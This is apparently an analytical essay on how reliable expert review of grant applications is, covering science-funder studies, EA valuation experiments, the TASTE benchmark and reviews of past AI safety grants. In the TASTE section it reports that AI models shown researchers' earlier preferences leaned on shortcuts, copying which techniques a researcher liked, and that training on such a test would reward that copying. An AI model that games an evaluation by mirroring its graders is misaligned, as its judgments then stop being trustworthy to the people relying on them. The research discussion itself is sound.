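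| Funder | Reviews per application | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

None of the funders comes close to a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". Foundation Dam's low figure is partly due to its applicants. Its reviewers differed by the fewest points on average, but they gave most applications similar scores, so differences between applications could account for little of the variation in scores.

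In the earlier model of correlated judges, ρ can't be higher than the correlation between the judges' scores, so here it is at most about 0.29. Five reviewers are therefore worth at least 2.3 independent ones, and averaging their scores should help these science funders a good deal.

Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, so replacing difficult reviewers would have done little to reduce disagreement. Correcting for each reviewer's leniency would have reduced it by about 1.5%. Contrary to the team's prediction, reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. They may notice more points on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Reviewers required to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. On this evidence,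 a funder that wants more consistent scores would do better to pay reviewers to spend more time on each application than to look for more specialized reviewers.

In contrast to studies that found low agreement, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among reviewers of a European Union program, even before they discussed the proposals. The EU normally assigns three experts to each proposal and has them agree on a score. Most applications received high marks, so their strength may have contributed to the agreement. It is hard to say how much copying the procedure would help another funder.

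### What the scores predict

Reviewers who disagree might still be right on average. To test this, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH ranks each application against others and gives it a percentile score, where 0 is the best. Li and Agha compared these scores with the papers each grant produced within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents.

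Among grants from the same year and review committee, a score about ten points worse was associated with 20% fewer citations. Part of this difference arose because reviewers favored applicants who had already published influential work. When Li and Agha accounted for publication records, the difference fell to 15%. Also accounting for career stage, past grants and the prestige of the applicant's institution hardly changed it. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. The scores were especially informative about major successes, as a score ten points worse was associated with 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%.

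Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations at all.

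Both results can be right. In the reanalysis, percentile scores ten points higher were associated with about 96 fewer citations per grant on average. But individual grants varied much more than that. In the full sample, the median grant had 116 citations, the mean was 291 and the standard deviation was 574. An average difference of 96 is easy to detect across 100,000 grants but nearly useless for choosing between two applicants.

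The choice of sample also matters because reviewers find it easier to separate strong applications from weak ones than to rank the strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time that a poor application fell short of a hypothetical funding line, but only 33% to 35% of the time that a top one passed. Fang and colleagues removed the weaker grants, which left the harder task of distinguishing among strong ones. They still found that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. Li and Agha also found the steepest relationship between scores and outcomes at that end of the scale.

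For a funder with a large portfolio, even weak information can be worth paying for. If scores ten points worse go with 15% fewer citations, a portfolio with scores ten points better would receive about 17% more citations. But an applicant who missed the funding cutoff by a few points has good reason to feel unlucky.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither can show what the NIH missed. But about 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than 50, and the NIH had presumably funded them as exceptions. These grants earned more citations than expected from their scores, so the officials who approved them may have noticed something the panels had not.

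### Novel ideas and familiar fields

Averaging cannot remove biases that most reviewers share. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested for two such biases at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers evaluated 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150 on endocrine-related disease. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

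Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is large compared with the typical variation of 1.7 points after allowing for differences in proposal quality and evaluator harshness. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, closeness must have caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's faults. If only the closest experts had judged, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking.

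Highly novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount, although a little novelty raised scores. This result is less certain because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Some of the most novel ideas may really have been less promising.

A think tank's proposal on AI treaties could therefore lose a point because its evaluator knows a lot about treaties, while a proposal on a topic its evaluator knows less well is judged less harshly. Lightcone Commons, which lets evaluators keep to their own subjects, could have this problem if each subject attracts different evaluators. Giving every application one specialist and one generalist would make the scores fairer to compare. The bias may be different in AI strategy, however, because the medical evaluators judged anonymous proposals. A specialist in AI strategy will often know the applicant, and may be kinder to a colleague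 than to a stranger with the same idea.

### What a first grant does to a track record

Funders that rely on track records need to know whether past grants reveal ability or just create advantages. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, examined a Dutch program that gives recent PhDs up to €250,000. The program funds all applicants ranked above a cutoff and no others. Applicants within one or two places of the cutoff should be almost equally good, so a large gap later between those above and those below is probably an effect of the grant.

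Of the applicants just above the funding line, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below. Within eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). Yet their publications and citations showed no jump at the line, so a later funder would have been wrong to take the extra grants as a sign of greater ability.

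Only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Dividing each group's overall success rate by its application rate shows that about 25% of the losers who applied got the grant, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of all the losers would have won. The losers' fewer applications explain roughly a third of the 16-point gap in overall success, and their lower success rate when they did apply explains the rest. Winners who applied might have succeeded more often because of the first grant's prestige, or because it gave them time to write a better proposal.

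A replication suggests that the Dutch case was unusually severe. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) studied 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers got a later grant. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers did, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall gap therefore reflected differences between the applicants. Where early funding did help, it helped mainly because winners applied again more often. Reviewers didn't clearly favor people with earlier grants.

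*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a 2026 study of British applicants, found a result closer to the Dutch one. An early grant led to more research income but no other overall difference in academic output, although women who won grants gained more citations and influence than women who did not.

These studies give funders of AI strategy research good reason to put less weight on an applicant's earlier grants, especially small or marginal ones, and to look at the work itself. Bol and colleagues also propose telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good ones don't give up. This should take little effort, but Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals gave most rejected applicants no feedback. Discouragement could do more harm in AI strategy than in the sciences Bol and colleagues studied, because an independent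 strategy researcher who is rejected may have to leave the field, while a Dutch scientist who loses one competition may still have a university post.

Funders can also use track records by funding a person for longer and letting them choose the projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints biologists for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, whereas NIH grants pay for defined projects over shorter periods. In a 2011 study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated that the program increased the Hughes investigators' publications by 39% and their papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also produced more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, as one would expect if they were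 taking more risks.

The institute may have spotted promise that the economists could not measure, which would exaggerate the benefit. Its program also combined generous funding with freedom and patience, so it is unclear which part helped most. For AI strategy, the difficult step would be deciding whether to renew funding after five years. The institute can ask whether an investigator has made important discoveries, but a strategy funder would have to rely largely on its staff's opinion of the work.

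### One official's discretion

The best measurements of what happens when one person can overrule the reviewers come from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency that funds energy technology. Its program directors, who are technical experts on three-year terms, collect outside reviews and then recommend the projects they think best. The agency's head nearly always agrees. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, averaging three reviews each, and 165 completed projects.

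The directors often used their freedom to depart from the reviewers' average scores. If the agency had funded the same number of proposals in each program strictly by average score, about 55% of the completed projects would not have been funded. With random selection, that figure would have been about 69%, so the directors didn't ignore the reviews entirely. They seem to have looked for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. A proposal was more likely to be funded if its highest score was high, while a low lowest score made no clear difference once the highest was taken into account. Directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", even among those with the same average score.

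The projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project led to a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. They found few significant differences, although projects whose lowest score was low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

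With only 165 projects, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its estimates are consistent with rescued projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication. The follow-up was also short for an agency that hopes to transform the energy system over decades. The paper discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that supports some companies that have ARPA-E funding.

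Even if the rescued projects did equally well, the reason is unclear. The directors may have seen merits that the reviewers missed, or the scores may predict later success so poorly that directors could have done as well by choosing at random. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, and Goldstein and Kearney had no results for those.

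ARPA-E's directors had several outside reviews to consult when deciding, but many AI strategy investigators and regrantors have none. The directors' record therefore supports letting a specialist overrule a panel more than it supports having no panel. The agency also kept the scores, which helps because anyone can see how often a director departed from them. A strategy funder could do the same by asking two or three outsiders to score each serious application before the investigator makes a recommendation.

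### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank good applications, funders could choose among them without a ranking. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH ask reviewers to identify the top 20% and then choose among those at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between applications it can't rank against each other, and the British Academy has tried a similar approach with small grants.

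These programs show that a funder can run a lottery. It takes years to learn whether the winners do as well as a panel's choices, but the NIH scores suggest the difference would be small among strong applications. A lottery saves reviewers' time and, after the first screening, gives unfashionable ideas the same chance as popular ones. It might also do less damage to the losers' careers, since losing a draw is weak evidence about their ability.

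If AI strategy funders chose grants by lottery, they would need to screen applications more strictly before the draw than most science funders would, to keep out harmful projects. A lottery would also be wasteful if one project were clearly much better than the rest, as funders who practice hits-based giving assume. Lotteries make most sense for small, similar grants, such as fellowships for new researchers.

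Random selection would also create two comparable groups, so these funders could learn how their money affects people's careers without needing a cutoff like the Dutch one. Suppose 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers would still be working on AI strategy three years later. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 95 people in each group. A funder that held a draw among 40 applicants each year and funded half of them would need five years to reach that number, or two or three if it joined with another funder.

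### What citations can stand in for

All the studies of prediction use citations, publications or patents as signs of good research. Li and Agha would have preferred to measure effects on health, but found them too difficult to trace. Citations are also a form of expert opinion. The scientists who cite a paper often trained in the same traditions as the people who reviewed the proposal, and both groups may follow the same fashions. A panel that favors a popular but mistaken theory will appear to predict well as long as the theory stays popular. The true link between review scores and scientific value could therefore be weaker than the NIH data suggest. It could also be stronger, because citations are a crude measure of value.

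Citations are a worse guide to the quality of research in AI strategy than in medicine. Medical researchers eventually test a false theory with an experiment, and doctors notice when patients fail to recover. Strategy researchers might cite one another's argument about an arms race for 20 years without anyone finding out whether it was right. Influential work can also do harm, so a panel that was excellent at predicting citations might pick the proposals a funder should most want to avoid.

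AI strategy funders have too few grants to repeat the NIH analysis, even if they accepted citations as a measure. Among strong NIH applications, the correlation between scores and citations was about 0.09. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% probability takes roughly 1,000 grants, but Muehlhauser's list of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants up to 2020 had 37. If expert scores were equally informative in AI strategy, funders couldn't detect it from their own records.

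Agreement between reviewers is much easier to study, because it only requires several people to judge the same applications independently. Strategy reviewers could well disagree more than medical reviewers, since they dispute which outcomes are desirable as well as which projects will work. In the Norwegian data, disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, although nearly all of the data for that comparison came from one funder. But strategy reviewers could instead agree more, because so many of them belong to the same small community. Ratings of AI safety work by several independent judges can help settle which effect is stronger.

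## Tests of agreement among judges of AI safety and strategy work

Very few people have tested whether informed judges agree on the value of AI safety and strategy work. Each test had only six to ten judges, and they often disagreed at least as much as the science reviewers did.

### Fifteen works and six judges

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare the value of 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each spent an hour or two on the task. Sempere estimated that the six would together grant several million dollars as advisers to various funds.

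An app showed the judges two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Suppose a judge compares a blog post, a survey and a paper on AI treaties. The judge says that the survey is worth 4 blog posts and the treaty paper is worth 5 surveys, but on being asked directly says that the treaty paper is worth 45 blog posts. With the blog post as the unit, the treaty paper is worth 4 × 5 = 20 by way of the survey and 45 directly. Sempere combined such answers with a geometric mean:

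value of the treaty paper = √(20 × 45) = 30

The treaty paper then scores 30, the survey 4 and the blog post 1. A geometric mean suits ratios because it treats "ten times as valuable" and "a tenth as valuable" as equal and opposite. One commenter suggested a different method, placing every work on a logarithmic scale so that the gaps fit all the answers as closely as possible, which here gives 34, 5.2 and 1. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, later proposed a statistical model for the same problem.

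Sempere also combined the judges' estimates by taking their geometric mean. If one judge valued the treaty paper at 30 blog posts and another at 0.3, the combined value would be √(30 × 0.3) = 3, which neither judge believes.

The six judges ranked the works in a fairly similar order but gave very different estimates of how far apart they were. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable work about 126,000 times as valuable as the least, while for Gavin Leech the ratio was about 4 trillion. A commenter called Gavin, presumably Leech, defended numbers of this size. He argued that a short wiki entry has 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, covers an issue 1,000 times less important and makes 1,000 times fewer new points, which together give a factor of 100 billion. Another commenter cited an argument that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of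 five.

The judges' orderings were similar, so a funder that only has to pick the best few applications could still use their judgments. The differences in their values would be a problem for a funder that has to decide how much to give each application, because an ordinary average would mostly reflect whoever used the largest numbers.

The judges also contradicted themselves. When Sempere multiplied Misha Yagudin's answers for the steps between two works, one came out 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as the other, but Yagudin's direct comparison gave a factor of 33. In another case, the direct comparison gave a factor of 10 and the steps gave 50,000. The judges worked quickly and might have done better with more time. Linch Zhang, one of the six judges, said he had very little intuition for the impact of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact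 depends on whether a few specific things happen. He also rated one of his own posts much higher than the other judges did, though he was among the harsher judges of another of his posts.

Some participants were confused about what "value" meant, which may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two teams would each have discovered the same result without the other. Each team's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other would have found the result anyway. The Shapley value, which splits the credit, gives each team half. Counting the total value of a team's work gives each team full credit. Three judges who agreed on every fact could therefore score the same team 0, 0.5 and 1 because they defined value differently.

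David Reinstein raised a related problem in the comments. He was looking for ways to improve the ratings used by The Unjournal, a non-profit that pays people to evaluate research in public. He thought it inadequate to multiply the probability that a paper is true by its value if true, since what matters is how much the paper improves people's knowledge. One could instead ask how much it improves funding and policy decisions, but he noted that this leaves out its effects on other researchers. It would also assign no value to a sound paper that only confirms what a ministry already planned to do. The Unjournal's evaluators give ratings meant to be comparable across papers, so these ratings could help measure agreement about AI governance research, provided the evaluators all mean the same thing by a high score.

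### Open Philanthropy's grants of 2018

Six months later, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) reported a test on actual grants. Six judges estimated the value of nine grants after the fact, when they could know something about the results. Two of the grants supported strategy work: $429,770 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, and $400,000 for policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Four of the judges had also taken part in the first study, so the second was a weak independent check on it.

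Each judge was to value the grants in two ways. For the first, judges used the comparison app, which now accepted ranges such as "1 to 10 times as valuable". For the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. For many grants, the same judge's two 90% ranges did not overlap. A judge who is 90% sure that a grant is worth 10 to 100 units and also 90% sure that it is worth 500 to 1,000 is badly overconfident about at least one of the two ranges.

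The judges then discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. For one grant, the widest of the six final ranges was 0.1 to 1,000, the narrowest was 48 to 90, and another was −16 to 54. All six overlap between 48 and 54, but overlap is a weak test of agreement here. The widest range would overlap with almost any other, and the judge whose range began below zero thought the grant might have done harm.

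Sempere called the convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. The judges may have learned facts from one another or given in to social pressure. They had also all read a briefing by Sempere that included some of his opinions. He suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants and comparing the answers. This matters because, in the NIH experiment described earlier, discussion brought reviewers closer together within each panel but not across panels. In the comments on Sempere's first study, one commenter warned that sharing opinions can make funding more cautious, because people give more weight to the weak points that others raise than to the strong ones. Gavin replied with a simpler safeguard, which was that a funder could allocate part of the money using the rankings from before the discussion.

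Many of the judges thought one grant accounted for most of the value. One judge gave the Oxford grant 71% of the total, 3.3 times as much as the next grant, although it had received only about a tenth of the money. Funders who practice hits-based giving expect this pattern, but the judges may have expected it for the same reasons. Their answers are therefore much better evidence of what people in this circle believe about AI safety grants than of how the value is distributed.

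Sempere also tried valuing GovAI, which grew out of the Oxford work, step by step. He supposed a 12% chance that AI as capable as humans arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind is the builder, and an improvement from 50% to 55% in the chance that things go well. Multiplying these gives:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16%

The resulting reduction in the risk of catastrophe is twice the 0.081% that Sempere reported. The advantage of this method is that anyone can see which number to dispute, in this case the five-point improvement. Sempere based it mostly on GovAI's founder having taken a senior post at DeepMind. He could imagine a better estimate being below half a point, which would cut the result to less than a tenth of its size. A judge who thought GovAI's influence was harmful would enter a negative number.

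The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere thought that, at that rate, the equivalent of one full-time person could cover all the grants that effective altruist funders make in a year. The time needed is therefore a weak reason not to collect several judgments of the same grant, at least for larger grants.

### TASTE and its 92 pairs

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, ran a more careful test of whether AI models can judge AI safety research. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

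Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, these researchers agreed about as often as would be expected by chance, and discussion did not increase their agreement. Only the researchers who felt sure of their judgment after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance. The rise from 59% to 68% is based on only about 70 comparisons at each stage, so it could be due to chance.

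Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the first researcher's ranking of a pair 77% of the time. This estimate comes from 85 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 86%. A stricter measure, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

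The 77% agreement rate therefore applies to cases chosen because they were clear. A funder's hardest decisions are between applications that look similarly good, and these results provide no evidence that experts would agree on those.

### From agreement to correctness

When guessing would produce 50% agreement, 77% agreement is (77 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two judges would agree this often if they shared a view on 54% of the pairs and each tossed a coin for the other 46%, because the coins would match half the time (54% + 23% = 77%).

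How often such judges are right depends on whether the view they share is correct. Each judge picks the better proposal 77% of the time if that view is always correct and 23% of the time if it is always wrong, but the judges agree 77% of the time in both cases. If the judges instead make their errors independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. The data cannot distinguish these cases because nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which were worth the effort.

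Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, draws the same distinction. People can call research good because it works or because respected researchers say so. Ruby argues that only the second reason is available for work on aligning superintelligent AI. The danger is that researchers may owe their reputations to one another's opinions. The ten TASTE judges all came from one fellowship program and one research center, which makes shared errors more likely.

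Baig and colleagues also reviewed recordings of the discussions to see why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Another 17% arose because a researcher had misread the text, and 9% because a researcher did not know of earlier work. More careful reading should fix the last two kinds of disagreement, but not the first two.

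Strategy papers are probably harder to judge in the respects that cause the lasting disagreements. A safety proposal like those in TASTE describes an experiment for one or two people over four months, so a reader can ask whether it would produce a result. To judge a paper on AI treaties, a reader has to predict how governments will behave and whether the policy would help or harm. In other respects the TASTE judges had the harder task. The same model wrote every proposal and had already filtered out weak ones, so the proposals differed less in quality, and the judges had no author's record to go on. Strategy reviewers usually know who wrote the paper. This may well make them agree more often, but it need not make them more accurate if they are all relying on the same reputation.

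Judges in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest assessed finished arguments about AI risk, but a list of winners cannot show how closely the judges agreed or whether another panel would have chosen the same essays.

### AI models as judges

The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. A model that guessed at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of 19 such models, the number tested, would do so about half of the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which suggests that the result was not all luck. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41%. The advances that have made recent models much better at mathematics and programming have not made them choose as these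 researchers do.

One commenter on *TASTE* called the comparison with humans unfair because the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. The team accepted in a reply that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter thought both sides were too limited, since the humans had about ten minutes for each proposal and the models could not search the web.

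Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it sided with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to, and that they improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs when the question was hidden. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a funder that issues a call for proposals compares answers to the same question, so this weakness could matter a great deal. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. A funder can easily reduce that problem by asking in both orders.

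A mediocre judge is still worth consulting if its errors are independent of the other judges' errors. If two experts are each right 87% of the time and make unrelated errors, they will disagree on 23% of pairs. Settling those disagreements by coin toss leaves their joint accuracy at 87%. Letting an AI model with independent errors and 60% accuracy decide raises it to 89%, while a third equally good expert would raise it to 95%. The model adds about a quarter as much accuracy as the third expert, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

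A model's errors would probably not be so independent, because models learn from much the same papers and forum posts as the people who evaluate applications. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training a model to score well on a test like TASTE would encourage more of this copying of opinions. To get a perfect score, a model would always have to choose what one confident researcher had chosen, so it would lose points if it identified a real flaw that every researcher had missed.

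A model could earn trust more easily where experiments can show that it was right and the experts were wrong. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on judgment in experimental research. In the comments on *TASTE*, one of its creators expected models to get much better at research judgments that are easy to check, but was unsure how much of that skill would transfer to judgments that are hard to check. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, which its creators consider a decent measure of how much the work helped its field. This measure doesn't require a panel of experts, but it depends on what other researchers choose to cite.

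*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by six models with the research that people in the same fields went on to publish. The models proposed similar tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as a sign that those directions were weak. The low ratings could also partly reflect the bias against novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found among medical reviewers, and only carrying out the ideas would show whether they were weak.

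In AI strategy, where experiments can't settle the questions, a funder could learn more by using a model to look for specific faults than by asking it for a score. If the model flags a misstated law or an overlooked study, a person can check. The funder could also have people record their own scores before they see the model's, then count how often the model raised a valid point that all of them had missed. A model that rarely does so adds little to what the panel already thinks. Five funders who use the same model gain little more than one extra opinion among them.

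## What funders' reviews of past grants found

Expert ratings can measure how much people agree about a proposal, but a funder can also review its grants a few years later to see what came of them. Few funders of AI safety and strategy work have published such reviews. Most of the published reviews come from people with ties to the funder or its grantees, and they cover very few strategy grants.

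### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed the grants that the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. By the time of the review, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the project, was on the fund's April 2019 list for a $70,000 grant. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

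For each of the remaining 23 grants, Sempere judged whether the grantee had done what the fund said the money was for, or something about as valuable. He relied mostly on brief searches of Google and two internet forums.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
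| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30% to 40%, but 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. His lower figure seems to fit only if the total includes the five grants he skipped, in which case the successes make up 39% of the grants and 33% of the money. The true rate among the 23 could be anywhere from 48%, if the six grants with little information all failed, to 74%, if they all succeeded. When Sempere followed up on some grants, he learned that a few grantees who had seemed inactive had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

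The two verdicts Sempere published in detail show what he counted as success. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. Sempere added that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain. He rated the other grant, $50,000 for a community center in Moscow, as successful as expected, relying largely on the organizer's own account.

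Sempere kept the other verdicts private, although he showed them to some of the fund's managers, who found them at least somewhat useful. He worried that a negative public review would hurt researchers who had taken a reasonable risk, and that some of his judgments were wrong. These are good reasons to protect individuals, but outsiders can't check his ratings without seeing them. The April 2019 round included at least three grants for AI strategy or governance, and he published no verdict on any of them. They paid for role-playing exercises about AI scenarios ($40,000), independent research on AI forecasting and strategy ($30,000) and a careers workshop ($17,900).

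He also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did much better than the rest. This supports judging applicants by their track records, though his method may have exaggerated the pattern, since people with a history of public work are easier to find online.

Even an exact success rate would be little help in judging a fund that practices hits-based giving, because it counts a modest success and an enormous one equally. A fund with two successes worth 100 units each has done more good than a fund with 20 successes worth one unit each. Sempere was disappointed by the rate but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter concluded nearly the opposite, that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The table cannot show which of them was right, because it also gives every success the same weight.

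### What followed at the fund

The next public check, *Review of Past Grants*, came from an outsider in 2024. It complained that EA Funds, the group of funds that included the LTFF, published lists of its grants but no reports on their outcomes. Its main example was a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about an AI safety problem. In the comments, the fund manager who had evaluated the application agreed that the developer seemed to have done little with the money, so the grant looked bad in retrospect. But the manager said most early-stage projects end this way, and that the fund made the grant when money was abundant and good opportunities were hard to find.

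The outsider mentioned many other disappointing grants, including some to independent researchers who had not published a paper. These cases don't show how often the fund's grants fail, since anyone who searches a large database for odd grants will find some. But the fund's managers had no published results with which to answer the criticism. One manager wrote that better public reviews would be among their top priorities if they had more time. Another said the fund had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results, and listed AI governance among the areas that most needed a review.

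The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced its closure in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers says that a new team should not inherit the name, because the fund's track record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". The announcement does not assess how the grants turned out. That omission also matters to donors to Lightcone Commons, who have to decide whose judgment to trust, because some of the fund's managers are now evaluating applications there.

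### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy tested something easier to measure: whether its investigators could predict what would happen after a grant. Its staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to *Internal Forecasts*. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analyzed the 2,850 forecasts they had made by March 2022, across all the causes the funder supported. Prieto also worked for the funder, and later moved from its AI governance team to its forecasting team, according to Tereick, who took charge of forecasting in August 2023.

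Of these predictions, 1,345 were due for scoring. Staff had scored 743 as true or false, marked 115 as "not assessed" and left 487 overdue, so the results cover only 55% of those due. Many of the missing predictions were about active grants, and investigators usually score those predictions when they consider a renewal. Investigators scored their own predictions because they were the ones in contact with the grantees. Prieto acknowledged that they might have interpreted ambiguous results in their own favor.

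Open Phil's staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they rated at 60% happened about 60% of the time. Predictions made with less than 10% confidence averaged 6% and came true 12% of the time. Those made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half of the time, but there were only eight of them. In the comments on the forum version of *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reported that a line through all the results had a slope between 0.77 and just under 1. A slope of 1 would be perfect, so the staff were probably somewhat too confident overall.

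The forecasts were much less good at separating events that happened from events that did not. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between forecast and result, where 0 is perfect. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, because every gap would be 0.5. The staff scored 0.217, which one can break down as follows:

Brier score = uncertainty of the events − resolution + calibration error

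0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

The uncertainty is 0.250 because roughly half of the predictions came true. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto reported a resolution of 0.037, and the calibration error can be calculated from the other figures. The forecasts therefore removed about 15% of the uncertainty (0.037 / 0.250). Untrained volunteers in a forecasting tournament scored 0.21, although on different questions. Most of the funder's forecasts took seconds or minutes to write, so its investigators might do better if they spent more time on them.

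Prieto's examples of forecasts include whether a grantee would hire support staff, have employees in two more European countries or find about 100 advocates to fund. The example closest to a final effect was about corporate promises that would improve the lives of more than 20 million hens. In Prieto's slides on the same work, the sample prediction is that a research institute will hire at least two postdocs. The larger problem is that none of these examples is about whether a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe.

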